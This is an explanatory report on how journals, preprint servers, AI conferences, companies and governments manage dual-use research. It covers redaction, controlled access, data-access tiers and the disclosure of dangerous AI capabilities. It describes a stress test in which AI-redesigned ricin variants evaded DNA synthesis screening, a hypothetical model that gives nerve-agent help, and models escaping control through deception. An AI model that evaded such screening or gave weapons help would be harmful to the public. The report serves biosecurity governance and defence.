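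One explanation is that very dangerous papers are rare, which is what Harris believes. Scientists may also drop or change risky work before they submit it. Rappert cites a 2007 survey in which nearly one in six US life scientists had altered their research because of worries about bioterrorism, though only 16% of those invited completed the survey.

Rappert's other explanations are less comforting. Reviewers may not know what to look for. They also judge one paper at a time, and since most papers add only a little to earlier work, it is hard to identify any single one as the dangerous step. And they usually assume that research brings benefits but expect proof of its risks. If Sharma and colleagues had extended their language-model screening to every bioRxiv paper that matched their search, it would have flagged about 1% of everything posted there. The Nature group flagged 0.04% of its biology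 submissions. Many of the model's flags were probably false alarms, but the gap is large enough that the editors may well have missed some papers that deserved a second look.

Review can change what a journal publishes even when no paper is rejected. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* reports that editors handling the riskiest virus papers have usually asked for more detail on safety and security precautions, and have often added an editorial about the scientific value of the work. These changes may reassure readers, but they don't make the result any harder to misuse.

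The editor of one journal told a 2008 meeting that the journal had rejected one manuscript on smallpox and another on anthrax after failing to resolve its concerns with the authors. Nightingale adds in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* that the smallpox manuscript's author had refused to make satisfactory changes and then published the paper elsewhere.

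Most journals may have no procedure for reviewing dual-use research. In a 2011 survey of 127 life sciences editors, only 11 said their journal had a written policy on it, and nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one. Yet nearly three quarters of the editors agreed they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity when reviewing manuscripts. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues wrote in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) that still only a minority of life sciences journals had written policies.

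On September 30, 2025, WHO brought together major publishers, editors and a preprint publisher to compare practices. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes author declarations, expert reviews and ways to escalate difficult cases, similar to those at ASM. The participants had trouble with conflicting definitions of dual-use research, researchers who were unaware of the issue, and new technologies such as AI. They concluded that publishers need more consistent assessments, more expertise in emerging fields and better management of sensitive data and code. Managing data and code matters a great deal for AI-based research, since an editor who reads only the manuscript may miss the most dangerous part of the submission.

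### Preprint servers

Journal review can do little about a paper already online. Musunuri and colleagues point out that preprints remove a late safeguard, because nobody can redact information once a public server has released it. They put more of the responsibility on authors, who should consult experts and the authorities before posting.

Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the 2025 workshop that bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine, screen submissions for dangerous material and escalate the riskier ones, much as ASM does. But he said they needed more resources and "a process for knowing what is something we should worry about". At Dryad, a repository for research data, human curators check every submission for sensitive material. If Dryad declines to publish a dataset, it refers the authors to a repository with more controlled access.

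This kind of attention is hard to give on a larger scale. The preprint server arXiv, which machine-learning researchers use heavily, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly double the monthly number two years earlier, according to its notice *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Spending five minutes checking each of those papers for danger would take about 3,400 hours, or a month's full-time work for 21 people. Five minutes might be enough to notice a paper about anthrax, but probably not to judge whether a new protein-design model could help someone make a toxin.

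Experts could review only the flagged papers. At the Nature group's old rate, September's submissions would have produced about 15 flags, few enough for a small panel to handle, but at the rate from the language-model screening of bioRxiv they would have produced more than 400. Neither rate applies exactly to a server that carries so much physics and mathematics, but the comparison suggests that the workload depends more on where the server sets its threshold for flagging than on how many papers arrive.

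In October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI. *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions still rose that month, to 42,152. The limit may eventually save moderators some time, but it isn't a safety measure, because one paper is enough to release a dangerous result.

### What machine-learning conferences tried

In machine learning, the most prestigious place to publish is often a conference. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began to require a "broader impact statement" on the good and bad effects that a paper's work might have on society. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, so authors didn't have to cut any science to fit it in.

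The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), based partly on two workshops held that May, recommended that every conference and journal adopt statements about the effects of research. But it warned that these would do more harm than good if they became another "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. Authors were supposed to think about the effects before starting a project, but a submission rule only requires them to write something at the end.

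The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group whose members include technology companies and universities, spent two years consulting the field. Some researchers thought they should concentrate on scientific progress alone. Others felt responsible for the effects of their work but had little idea what to do about them. The Partnership also saw that the statements could easily become generic. For example, everyone who makes facial recognition more accurate could write the same paragraph about surveillance, and a reviewer would learn nothing from it about the particular paper.

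For 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. It also set up an ethics review board to evaluate the risks of submitted papers. A checklist gives reviewers more uniform answers to assess than an essay does, but authors can tick boxes without much thought. ICLR, another large conference, adopted a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting.

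A case from May 2020 shows what can happen without a clear procedure. A university announced in a press release that Springer would soon publish a paper claiming to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A large group of researchers signed an open letter asking Springer to withdraw the offer. Springer replied that the paper had only been under consideration for a conference and its proceedings, and had been rejected. The researchers knew about the paper only because of the press release. ASM's keyword search would presumably have missed it, since it was about faces rather than a pathogen.

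### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations after these consultations:

1. Researchers should state in each paper what it contributes, why they did the work, what its consequences might be and how much computing it used. The computing figure helps others estimate who could afford to copy the result.
2. Researchers should make it normal to discuss consequences with colleagues throughout a project.
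3. Research leaders should review possible consequences early, while the team can still change its plans.
4. Research leaders should praise people who point out possible harms in their own work or a colleague's.
5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers assess how well authors have discussed the consequences.
6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate review, with experts from several disciplines, for papers that may be too risky to publish as they stand.

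Separating peer review from risk review is probably the most useful idea here. Suppose two teams submit equally capable tools for imitating a person's voice. One team explains in detail how fraudsters might use its tool, while the other mentions only film dubbing. If the conference judges the danger by what each team wrote, it will penalise the honest team and teach others to say less. Under the Partnership on AI's scheme, peer reviewers would give the honest team credit for a thorough discussion. The risk panel would then assess both tools itself, and could suggest redactions, a staged release or restrictions on who gets the code.

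Authors should also discuss risks in proportion to how much their paper adds. A small improvement might need only a sentence and a citation to earlier work on the same risks, while a breakthrough would need much more. This should cut down on generic statements, but it gives authors a reason to play down their contribution. A small improvement can also make a harmful application practical, which is another reason not to leave the decision to peer reviewers.

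The Partnership on AI acknowledged several drawbacks. Peer reviewers in AI already had too much to do. A published discussion of misuse could give criminals ideas, although a conference could require one for review and leave it out of the published paper. Completing a form might also make people think they had found all the risks. The field had no agreed scale of danger like biology's biosafety levels, so two panels could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same paper.

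It also suggested that AI researchers consider an advisory body similar to NSABB before a disaster prompts one. The H5N1 case offers mixed support for this idea, but such a body could at least advise small conferences that have no experts of their own.

### Review inside companies and laboratories

A company can review its researchers' work long before they submit it to a conference. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, examines how biology, computer security and nuclear research handle sensitive information, and adapts three procedures for companies developing advanced AI.

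The main proposal is a "catastrophic risk review board" with at least one member each from the company's technical safety, governance and security teams. The members would read each paper's abstract, skim the relevant parts and let most papers through at that stage. For the rest, they would advise the company's leaders to publish, to publish with some details removed or not to publish. They would have perhaps two weeks to do this. Wasil and colleagues didn't expect this to be much work. OpenAI's website listed 18 publications from 2022, and they guessed that a board would choose to examine only three to ten major decisions fully.

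The second procedure is a questionnaire that the research team fills in before a major decision. It asks how others could misuse the work, whether publication might intensify the race between AI companies, and what alternatives there are to releasing everything. Checklists have reduced fatal complications in health care, which is some reason to think simple questions can help. But a surgical checklist has clear steps, whereas a team that has already decided to publish can easily answer these questions in ways that justify doing so.

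The third procedure is meant to protect the credit that scientists would otherwise lose by staying silent. A team writes its paper as usual, adds a short statement of why it is holding the paper back, and puts both in an encrypted private repository with a time stamp. If another team later publishes the same finding, the first team releases its own paper and can prove it made the finding earlier. If nobody does so within a set period, the team may publish anyway.

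In 1676, the physicist Robert Hooke announced his law of springs as a Latin anagram, which meant nothing to his rivals until he revealed the solution. A team today could similarly withhold a paper but publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file. Readers couldn't reconstruct the paper from the hash, but they could use it to check the paper once it was released.

Holding back would still earn less recognition than publishing, because journalists and other scientists would probably split the credit between the two teams. Someone also has to decide when another paper is similar enough to trigger the release. More seriously, if a rival publishes an incomplete account of how to make a toxin, releasing the stored paper could supply whatever the rival left out. Automatic release makes more sense for a discovery whose main danger is that it speeds up the race between companies, which is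 largely what Wasil and colleagues had in mind. For anything closer to a weapon, the review board should review the paper again before its release.

All these procedures depend on people who work for the company. A board member who knows that the chief executive is excited about a paper might expect to be penalised for advising against publication. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that an outside organisation could eventually run the board. They leave each company to decide whether the board's advice should be binding.

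By early 2023 the leading companies were becoming more secretive, though they had disclosed little about how they decided what to publish. DeepMind had a review committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end. Anthropic said it rarely published work on making AI more capable because it didn't want to accelerate progress. OpenAI released GPT-4 without details of its size, hardware or training data, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

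OpenAI had both competitive and safety reasons to stay silent, so nobody outside the company could tell which had mattered more. The Partnership on AI pointed out that genuine caution can also backfire. A company might delay a release to develop safeguards, only for a competitor to launch a similar system without any.

Reviewers can lack guidance even where a review process exists. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has extended its dual-use reviews to computational research. Jim Brase, who works there, told the 2025 workshop that its staff make daily decisions about releasing data and models but lack the tools and policies to make them consistently. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation that builds biological AI models, had trouble finding guidance and brought in outside experts to help it write a single risk framework for all its models.

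### Is publication too late?

Imperiale has reviewed dangerous papers for both the government and a publisher, and he thinks the publication stage is "way too late in the process". By the time an editor sees a result, the authors may have described it in emails, conference talks and grant applications. They have also spent years on the work and need the paper for their careers. Harris adds that editors, universities and funding agencies also have reasons to want it published. Journal editors at the 2008 meeting said they weren't comfortable being the only gatekeepers and wanted someone to vet risky projects from the start.

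The other half of the objection is that authors can try another journal, as the smallpox author did. Even good reviewers struggle to prevent this if they work separately. Suppose each journal has an 80% chance of recognising and refusing a dangerous paper, and a determined author tries five journals. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the author has roughly a two in three chance of getting the paper published. If each journal had a 95% chance of catching it, the author would still succeed about 23% of the time. These figures are invented and treat the journals' decisions as independent, but they show how the least cautious journal can publish what the others refused.

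The usual argument for review at publication is that it can cover papers regardless of who paid for the research. Companies often announce results on their own websites instead, but earlier checks have bigger gaps. A funder can't review a project that it didn't fund, and an ethics board may never see a study without human subjects. Neither kind of review was routine for the drug-discovery exercise, but an editor and peer reviewers did see the paper and removed some of the details.

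How much harm a review just before publication can prevent also depends on the research. When the H5N1 papers reached the journals, the modified viruses already existed and could have escaped from a laboratory whatever the editors decided. The main risk of a computational result comes from releasing it, so a check just before release can still prevent much of the harm, though a team would waste less effort if someone raised the problem earlier.

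Safety review works only if it comes before the first release. A journal's careful review can prevent very little harm if the paper and its code were posted as a preprint three months earlier. For AI-based research, it would make more sense to put expert reviewers at preprint servers and code repositories, or to have universities and companies check risky papers before anyone uploads them.

Journals could also make it harder for researchers to seek out a more lenient venue. Harris suggested that journals adopt a uniform policy and refuse any paper whose authors had bypassed a required risk assessment. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed keeping a record of papers that reviewers had rejected because of their risk. A public record would help attackers find dangerous work, but editors could share one privately, so that those at a second journal would know why the first had rejected a paper.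 Editors at the 2008 meeting also liked the idea of an international advisory board, which would most help small journals with no biosecurity experts.

Review before publication would not stop an author determined to put a dangerous paper on a personal website, but few authors are that determined. When scientists identified a new type of botulinum toxin that had no effective treatment, they consulted several US government agencies themselves. They then asked the journal to publish their work without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed.

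## Publishing late or in part

The scientists who identified a new botulinum toxin published their paper but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence. Withholding part of a dangerous result is one of several options a team has between publishing everything and staying silent.

| Option | What readers get | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Everything, but later | Someone is working on a fix | Others may publish the result first |
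| Redaction | The paper without certain details | A few details carry most of the danger | Outsiders can't fully check the work |
| Summary results | Overall findings only | Policymakers need the finding but not the method | The finding itself may attract attackers |
| Controlled access | The paper, with sensitive material for vetted users only | Other researchers need the details to build defences | Someone has to vet users for years, and users may leak |

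Teams can combine these options. For a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft and its partners used a long delay and a partly redacted manuscript before settling on controlled access.

### The protein-design study

Scientists who want to make a protein usually order its DNA from companies that use software to check orders for known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that these companies would fail to recognise it.

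Horvitz and Wittmann used a computer to generate thousands of altered versions of the poison ricin. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run these versions through their screening software, which failed to detect them.

The team then had to decide who else to tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes the reasoning of Jacob Beal, whose employer, RTX BBN, makes screening software. The team felt it could tell anyone who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because secrecy would hardly slow them down. This is a reasonable way to estimate the added risk, though a skilled person can still have bad motives. Horvitz also told contacts in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for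 a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalls that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. But a patch that caught altered ricin might have missed other altered toxins, so the team tested a wider set of 72 proteins. Of these, 62 were toxins under export controls or of similar concern, and 10 came from viruses. The team generated a few hundred to a couple of thousand versions of each, around 70,000 in total, and ran them through the screening tools before and after patching.

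The most important versions were those that computer predictions rated as most likely to work like the original. Before patching, detection of these versions varied a lot between tools, and in some cases almost none were flagged. The patched tools flagged more of them, but because the team relied on predictions, the results don't show how many of the missed versions would have been toxic.

The confidential work lasted ten months. Around July 2024, the team told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the weakness and the updated software. The consortium is a group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries. The team released a preprint in December 2024 and published the *Science* paper in October 2025. Microsoft says the team delayed public disclosure until the protections were in place and widely adopted.

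This was close to an ideal case for delay. A fairly small group of companies could do most of the repair work by updating software. The team was also unusually well connected, since Horvitz had worked with the White House science office and could approach the suppliers' chief executives directly. The drug-discovery team would have found this much harder.

Even so, the team found it much harder to decide what to publish than to fix the software. Wittmann says the team wrote the paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release it. He hopes other teams can follow the example and avoid most of that delay.

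The patch will also need updating. James Diggans of Twist, a co-author, pointed out that the AI tools in the study were already two years old when the paper appeared, and he would like the exercise repeated every six months. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it would be a significant challenge to predict which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous. Software can compare a redesigned ricin with ricin, but there may be nothing to compare a completely new toxin with.

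Some of the organisations involved are now trying to make this kind of response routine. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe a consortium founded in 2024 to maintain a shared definition of dangerous sequences. Its members have taken part in several coordinated responses, including the Microsoft study. They have data-sharing agreements based on computer security practice and are setting up a standing working group. A joint body makes sense because the same weakness often affects many screening tools, so a researcher who told only one vendor would leave the others exposed.

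### How the access system works

The authors had received contradictory advice about how much to reveal. The team submitted a manuscript that left out some sensitive details and explained why, but the peer reviewers asked for some of those details. The authors' solution was to have a nonprofit group, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), control access to them. The system works as follows:

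1. A researcher applies to IBBIS and states their identity, affiliation and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Applicants need a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the material.
3. If the committee refuses, IBBIS tells the applicant why, and the applicant can respond.
4. An approved applicant signs a usage agreement, including non-disclosure terms, suited to the material requested.
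5. IBBIS can declassify material if the risk subsides. If IBBIS can no longer run the system, another trusted organisation takes over.

IBBIS divides the sensitive material into three tiers. The first contains the altered protein sequences, the second adds whether the screening tools caught them, and the third contains the code. The authors set these tiers by judging how much each item would help an attacker beyond what anyone could already do with public tools. This comparison also let them publish more. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, says the final paper restored a lot of information missing from the 2024 preprint.

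For example, a programmer at a start-up building new screening software might want to know which designs the old tools missed. The programmer could explain the project, give the company's details and ask for the second tier without the code. If the committee refused because it had never heard of the company, the programmer could send evidence that the company was real.

Microsoft funded the system with an endowment meant to support storage, distribution and review indefinitely. Horvitz modelled this on the endowment for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. A research grant typically lasts only a few years, but someone may still want to check the paper in 2040.

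*Nature* rejected selective sharing in 2012 partly because it was unclear who would hold the data and who would choose the recipients. Under the *Science* system, IBBIS holds the data and its committee chooses the recipients. Confidentiality is harder to ensure, because a signed agreement discourages leaks but can't prevent them. The export-law problem from the bird flu dispute could also recur.

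Alexanian described the system as a pilot and said IBBIS was already talking to other groups about using it for their data. There seems to be no public count of applications or approvals, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee is strict, lenient or has little to review. IBBIS could publish the number of applications, approvals and refusals in each tier, with the median waiting time, without revealing anything sensitive.

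### Restricting the data that AI learns from

IBBIS controls the results of a single study. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026), Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues propose starting controls earlier, with the data that developers use to train biological AI models. They would restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost all other biological data open. Their proposal builds on an appeal by more than 100 researchers at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

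*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in more detail. These don't correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
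| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outdoors or escape detection | Users with accredited identities, who log in with hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use, with work done inside a secure computing environment |
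| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | Advance screening and the strictest monitoring |

Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what models can do. Leaving out viral data made Evo 2 and another biological model, ESM3, worse at tasks involving viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting other human viruses and which coronavirus variants would escape immunity. This supports Inglesby and Hanke's warning that further training could partly undo the safeguard. But these experiments measured prediction and did not test whether the models could design a working virus.

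The ordering of the levels is less certain, because it assumes that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more useful for building dangerous models than genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough that way. The rules would also apply only to new data, so developers could still train on everything already public. They would therefore help most where laboratories have not yet collected the most dangerous measurements.

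Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a trained committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. Unlike the 2026 US policy, the rules would cover every researcher. They would apply to a computational group when it needed restricted data, although its finished model might still go unreviewed.

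They criticise older dual-use policies for relying on scientists to judge which results are "reasonably anticipated", because people judge this differently. Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system something. They recognise that clearer rules are needed to specify the virus families, types of data and quantities at each level. Until someone writes those rules, two laboratories could easily assign the same dataset to different levels.

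The proposal targets specialised biological models, which depend more directly on this kind of data. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu is not mainly worried about off-the-shelf chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

A disease outbreak would be the hardest test of restrictions on data. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, points out that much early research on the virus might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists shared the first genome on January 10, 2020, and vaccine developers were using data on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The *Science* proposal would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

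The post is sympathetic to the proposal but asks for an exception that doesn't depend on slow deliberation. One solution would be to release data on a newly identified human virus automatically after the first confirmed outbreak, unless the panel objected within, say, 48 hours. This would sometimes release data the panel later wished it had withheld. But keeping data secret by default could delay vaccines, which seems the worse mistake when a virus is already spreading between people.

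### Releasing AI models in stages

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the best-known early attempt to publish an AI model gradually. The company held back the larger versions in February 2019, then released them in steps, ending with the largest that November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an online interface without releasing the weights.

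With a staged release, the developer can watch for problems before releasing the next version, but people keep the versions they have already downloaded. If people can use the model only through an interface, the developer can screen requests, ban users and change the safeguards later. The evidence from GPT-2's staged release is hard to interpret, since a lack of visible misuse could mean that the model was fairly harmless, that the delay helped or that nobody noticed the misuse.

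Some biological tools now also have tiers of users. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations access to its mainline models for legitimate life sciences work. Applicants must describe their organisation and planned work. GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable biology model, has a separate access route. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* lets scientists apply to use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform, and reviews take up to 30 days.

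The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, wants developers to use this approach more widely. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching the type of access to the tool's risk. After its publication, Jaime Yassif of NTI wrote that the organisation would next define clear risk tiers and develop a platform to demonstrate managed access in practice.

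Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of biological design tools had safety measures in 2025. Many academic developers would have little reason to add them. A laboratory can post a model's weights once and get credit for an open tool, whereas running an access service takes servers, reviewers and money long after the student who built the model has left.

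### Leaks and tools that can't be divided

At the National Academies workshop, Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore doubted that tiered access could work well. "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control," he said. This is a strong objection to any system that gives users copies, and it gets stronger as the system approves more users. Suppose, as an illustration, that each approved user independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the material in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with 20 users and about 63% with 200, so vetting each person carefully may not be enough.

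The best response is to stop giving out copies of the data. In a trusted research environment, approved users run their code on a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check what they take out. Health researchers in England already use one called OpenSAFELY to study patients' records. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the same idea to the most sensitive pathogen data, and would forbid users to take away the weights of models trained on it. Health research environments like this one haven't had to support very large AI training runs, so the cost and convenience of doing so remain uncertain.

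Providers can also keep logs, watch for unusual downloads and put hidden watermarks in data so that investigators can trace a leaked copy. These measures deter careless or dishonest users but can't undo a leak. Watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that someone could plant one to frame another person.

Brase's other objection was that some products can't be released in parts. Researchers can publish a paper without its dataset, but a biological design system is useful only to people with access, and each person either has access or doesn't. Richard Sever replied more generally that researchers can release something limited and decide step by step how much more to reveal. For a design system, a partial compromise is to provide access through an interface, where the developer can limit the number of requests or block certain designs.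 An interface doesn't help users who need to modify the model itself, and a developer who publishes the weights gives up these controls.

Michael Imperiale questioned whether openness should still be the default. He thought the balance of risks and benefits had changed because biology has become cheaper and available to many more people. He pointed out that scientists already accept controlled access to data about human subjects. That precedent shows that science can continue under restrictions. But leaked medical records mainly harm the people in them, while a leaked pathogen design could harm people anywhere. Pathogen data may therefore need stricter controls, but on far fewer datasets.

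### Replication and fair access

Controlled access is better than redaction for catching mistakes, because independent scientists can apply for access to repeat the work. But non-disclosure terms could prevent a critic who finds an error from publishing the evidence. A fair agreement should let users publish their conclusions and have the committee review only the sensitive details, with a deadline so that it can't delay criticism indefinitely.

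The fear that gatekeepers will favour rich and famous institutions is also well founded. Scientists seeking human genetic data controlled by the National Institutes of Health have waited months for decisions. Some have complained that decisions seemed arbitrary or that committees wanted to block disfavoured research, and appeals are difficult or impossible. A committee that uses affiliation as evidence of legitimacy could make the same mistakes with a small university it doesn't recognise. Workshop participants worried that smaller organisations would lack the resources for detailed reviews, and wanted international collaboration so that the rules wouldn't simply reflect US practice.

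IBBIS partly addresses this by giving reasons and accepting explanations from people without an institution. Bloomfield and colleagues go further and propose guaranteed response times, independent appeals and a publicly funded secure platform that small laboratories could use. They would cover part of the platform's running costs with usage fees, which could again exclude poorer users unless someone subsidises the fees. A platform funded only by Congress might also do little for a laboratory in Kenya. Adding free access for researchers from low-income countries would be fairly cheap if the number of restricted datasets stays small.

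Vetting also takes effort that researchers may not be able to supply. Jennifer Gibson, of the data repository Dryad, told the workshop that a tiered system could be fairly easy to build but that deciding who should be responsible for it was harder. She didn't think it should be researchers. Several US universities are creating networks of data curators who help decide, long before a paper is ready, which data are suitable for sharing. These curators could identify datasets that need controlled access and pass them to an organisation such as IBBIS, which would vet the people who ask for them.

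## Reporting dangerous capabilities and flaws in AI models

A researcher who finds a problem in an AI model, unlike one with a dangerous dataset, can sometimes get the developer to fix it. If a chatbot gives too much help with cyberattacks, the company running it can retrain it, filter its answers or ban the people who misuse it. But a report to one company may leave most of the danger in place. Rival models often have the same problem, since companies train them on similar data in similar ways, and those companies can't act until someone tells them. And if a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded.

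It also matters whether the problem is a flaw or a capability. If a safety filter lets through requests it should block, the developer will usually want to fix it. But if a model is very good at finding software bugs, the developer may not think there is anything to fix, since they may have wanted the model to have that skill and it is useful to defenders as well as attackers.

### The software template

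Most proposals for reporting dangerous capabilities and flaws in AI models start from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice used for software. The finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a patch or an agreed deadline, usually about 90 days. If the bug affects several vendors, or the vendor doesn't reply, the finder can ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University for help.

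This works fairly well for a chatbot that leaks one customer's data to another, but less well when the problem is how the model behaves. Retraining usually just makes a bad answer less likely, and a slightly different request may bring it back, so it is hard to say when the vendor has fixed the problem.

A 90-day disclosure deadline is also a problem when nobody can remove a model's dangerous capability, because publishing the details on day 90 punishes the vendor by putting everyone else at risk. It would make more sense to publish once defences are in place, and to have someone other than the vendor decide whether the vendor needs more time.

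The vendor may not be the right recipient for a report. In Microsoft's protein-design study, companies that screen DNA orders fixed the problem, not the developers of the AI tools. A researcher who studies language models probably doesn't know which outsiders can help, so someone else needs to know.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapted the procedure for reporting software vulnerabilities so that it covers dangerous AI capabilities. After interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, they proposed a clearinghouse, preferably inside the US government, to collect evidence of these capabilities and pass it to whoever could respond.

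The study's definition of a dangerous capability comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It covers models that make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that can escape human control through deception. Many interviewees thought existing definitions were too vague. Companies might report too much to avoid liability, or too little if they feared that a report would not be legally protected.

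Anyone who found such a capability could report it, including the developer's own staff, evaluators under contract, independent researchers and government testers. They would send their evidence to both the developer and the clearinghouse. Clearinghouse staff would judge how serious the report was and which agency should handle it. They would collect only the details needed for that, because spies would want to steal that information. The agency would then verify the finding and, in serious cases, convene a working group. Depending on the danger, it might bring in other AI companies, cloud computing providers or DNA suppliers.

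All this is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it can succeed only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

Suppose a university team is building a chemistry tutor from a downloadable language model and finds that the model gives competent help with making a nerve agent. The team tells the developer and the clearinghouse which version it used, what the model could do, how the team tested it and who else knows. The team keeps the model's answers on a computer with no internet connection.

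The clearinghouse rates the report as serious and sends it to the agency responsible for chemical security. Government testers confirm the result and, when they test other models, find the same ability in another company's chatbot. That company adds a filter within a week. The first developer takes down its download page and postpones its next release, but 50,000 people already have the model. Attackers can easily get a copy, so the remaining protection is that they may not know what it can do. The agency asks chemical suppliers to watch for certain orders, and asks the team to hold its paper until the suppliers have started. Four months later, the team publishes a short warning that developers should test for this ability, without naming the model or showing its answers.

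For the chatbot, this is much like fixing a software bug. For the downloadable model, the clearinghouse can do little more than give chemical suppliers time to prepare, though that could still prevent an attack.

The team might never send the report. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found no clear place in the US government to send one. They also found that researchers could break the law just by confirming a result, for example if a model's answer contained nuclear secrets. Many employees and contracted evaluators had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no whistle-blower protection, and companies feared that officials would leak their trade secrets. There was no deadline for reporting, and no way to settle disagreements between a company and its evaluators about how serious a finding was.

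No US agency appears to have taken on the whole role since then. In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was collecting some test results from developers under Biden's order, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June, the department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Testing models is a useful part of the role, but it doesn't include taking reports from any researcher and passing them on to other agencies and companies.

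*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 prominent systems for reporting AI problems. Only one belongs to a US government agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and its form is for security incidents. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent, but hasn't yet done so, is not a security incident, so a chemistry team with such a model would probably still have to find the right official by itself.

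### Who should know what

If frontier AI developers sent all their reports to everyone, they would spread trade secrets and hazardous information. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest how to divide what developers report among different recipients. Their scheme covers routine reports as well as alarming discoveries.

| Information | Government | Other developers that take part | Independent experts |
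|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment, such as training methods, planned training runs and how people use the model | Yes | No | No |
| Risks and harms, such as safety test results, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigations, such as safeguards, security standards and customer screening, including cases where these failed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers receive other companies' information only if they contribute their own. Kolt and colleagues call this reciprocity, and hope it will encourage companies to join and prevent free-riding. Independent experts from universities and civil society advise officials on what to ask for, which should help in fields where the government has few specialists. The officials who receive reports need technical skill, good information security, enough independence to be impartial, and the legal power to act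 on them.

Companies are more likely to take part if only the government sees their commercial details. But commercial and safety information overlap. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a new way of aligning a model with its developer's intentions may both make the model safer and improve the product. A company could call the method commercial and keep it from rivals whose models would be safer with it.

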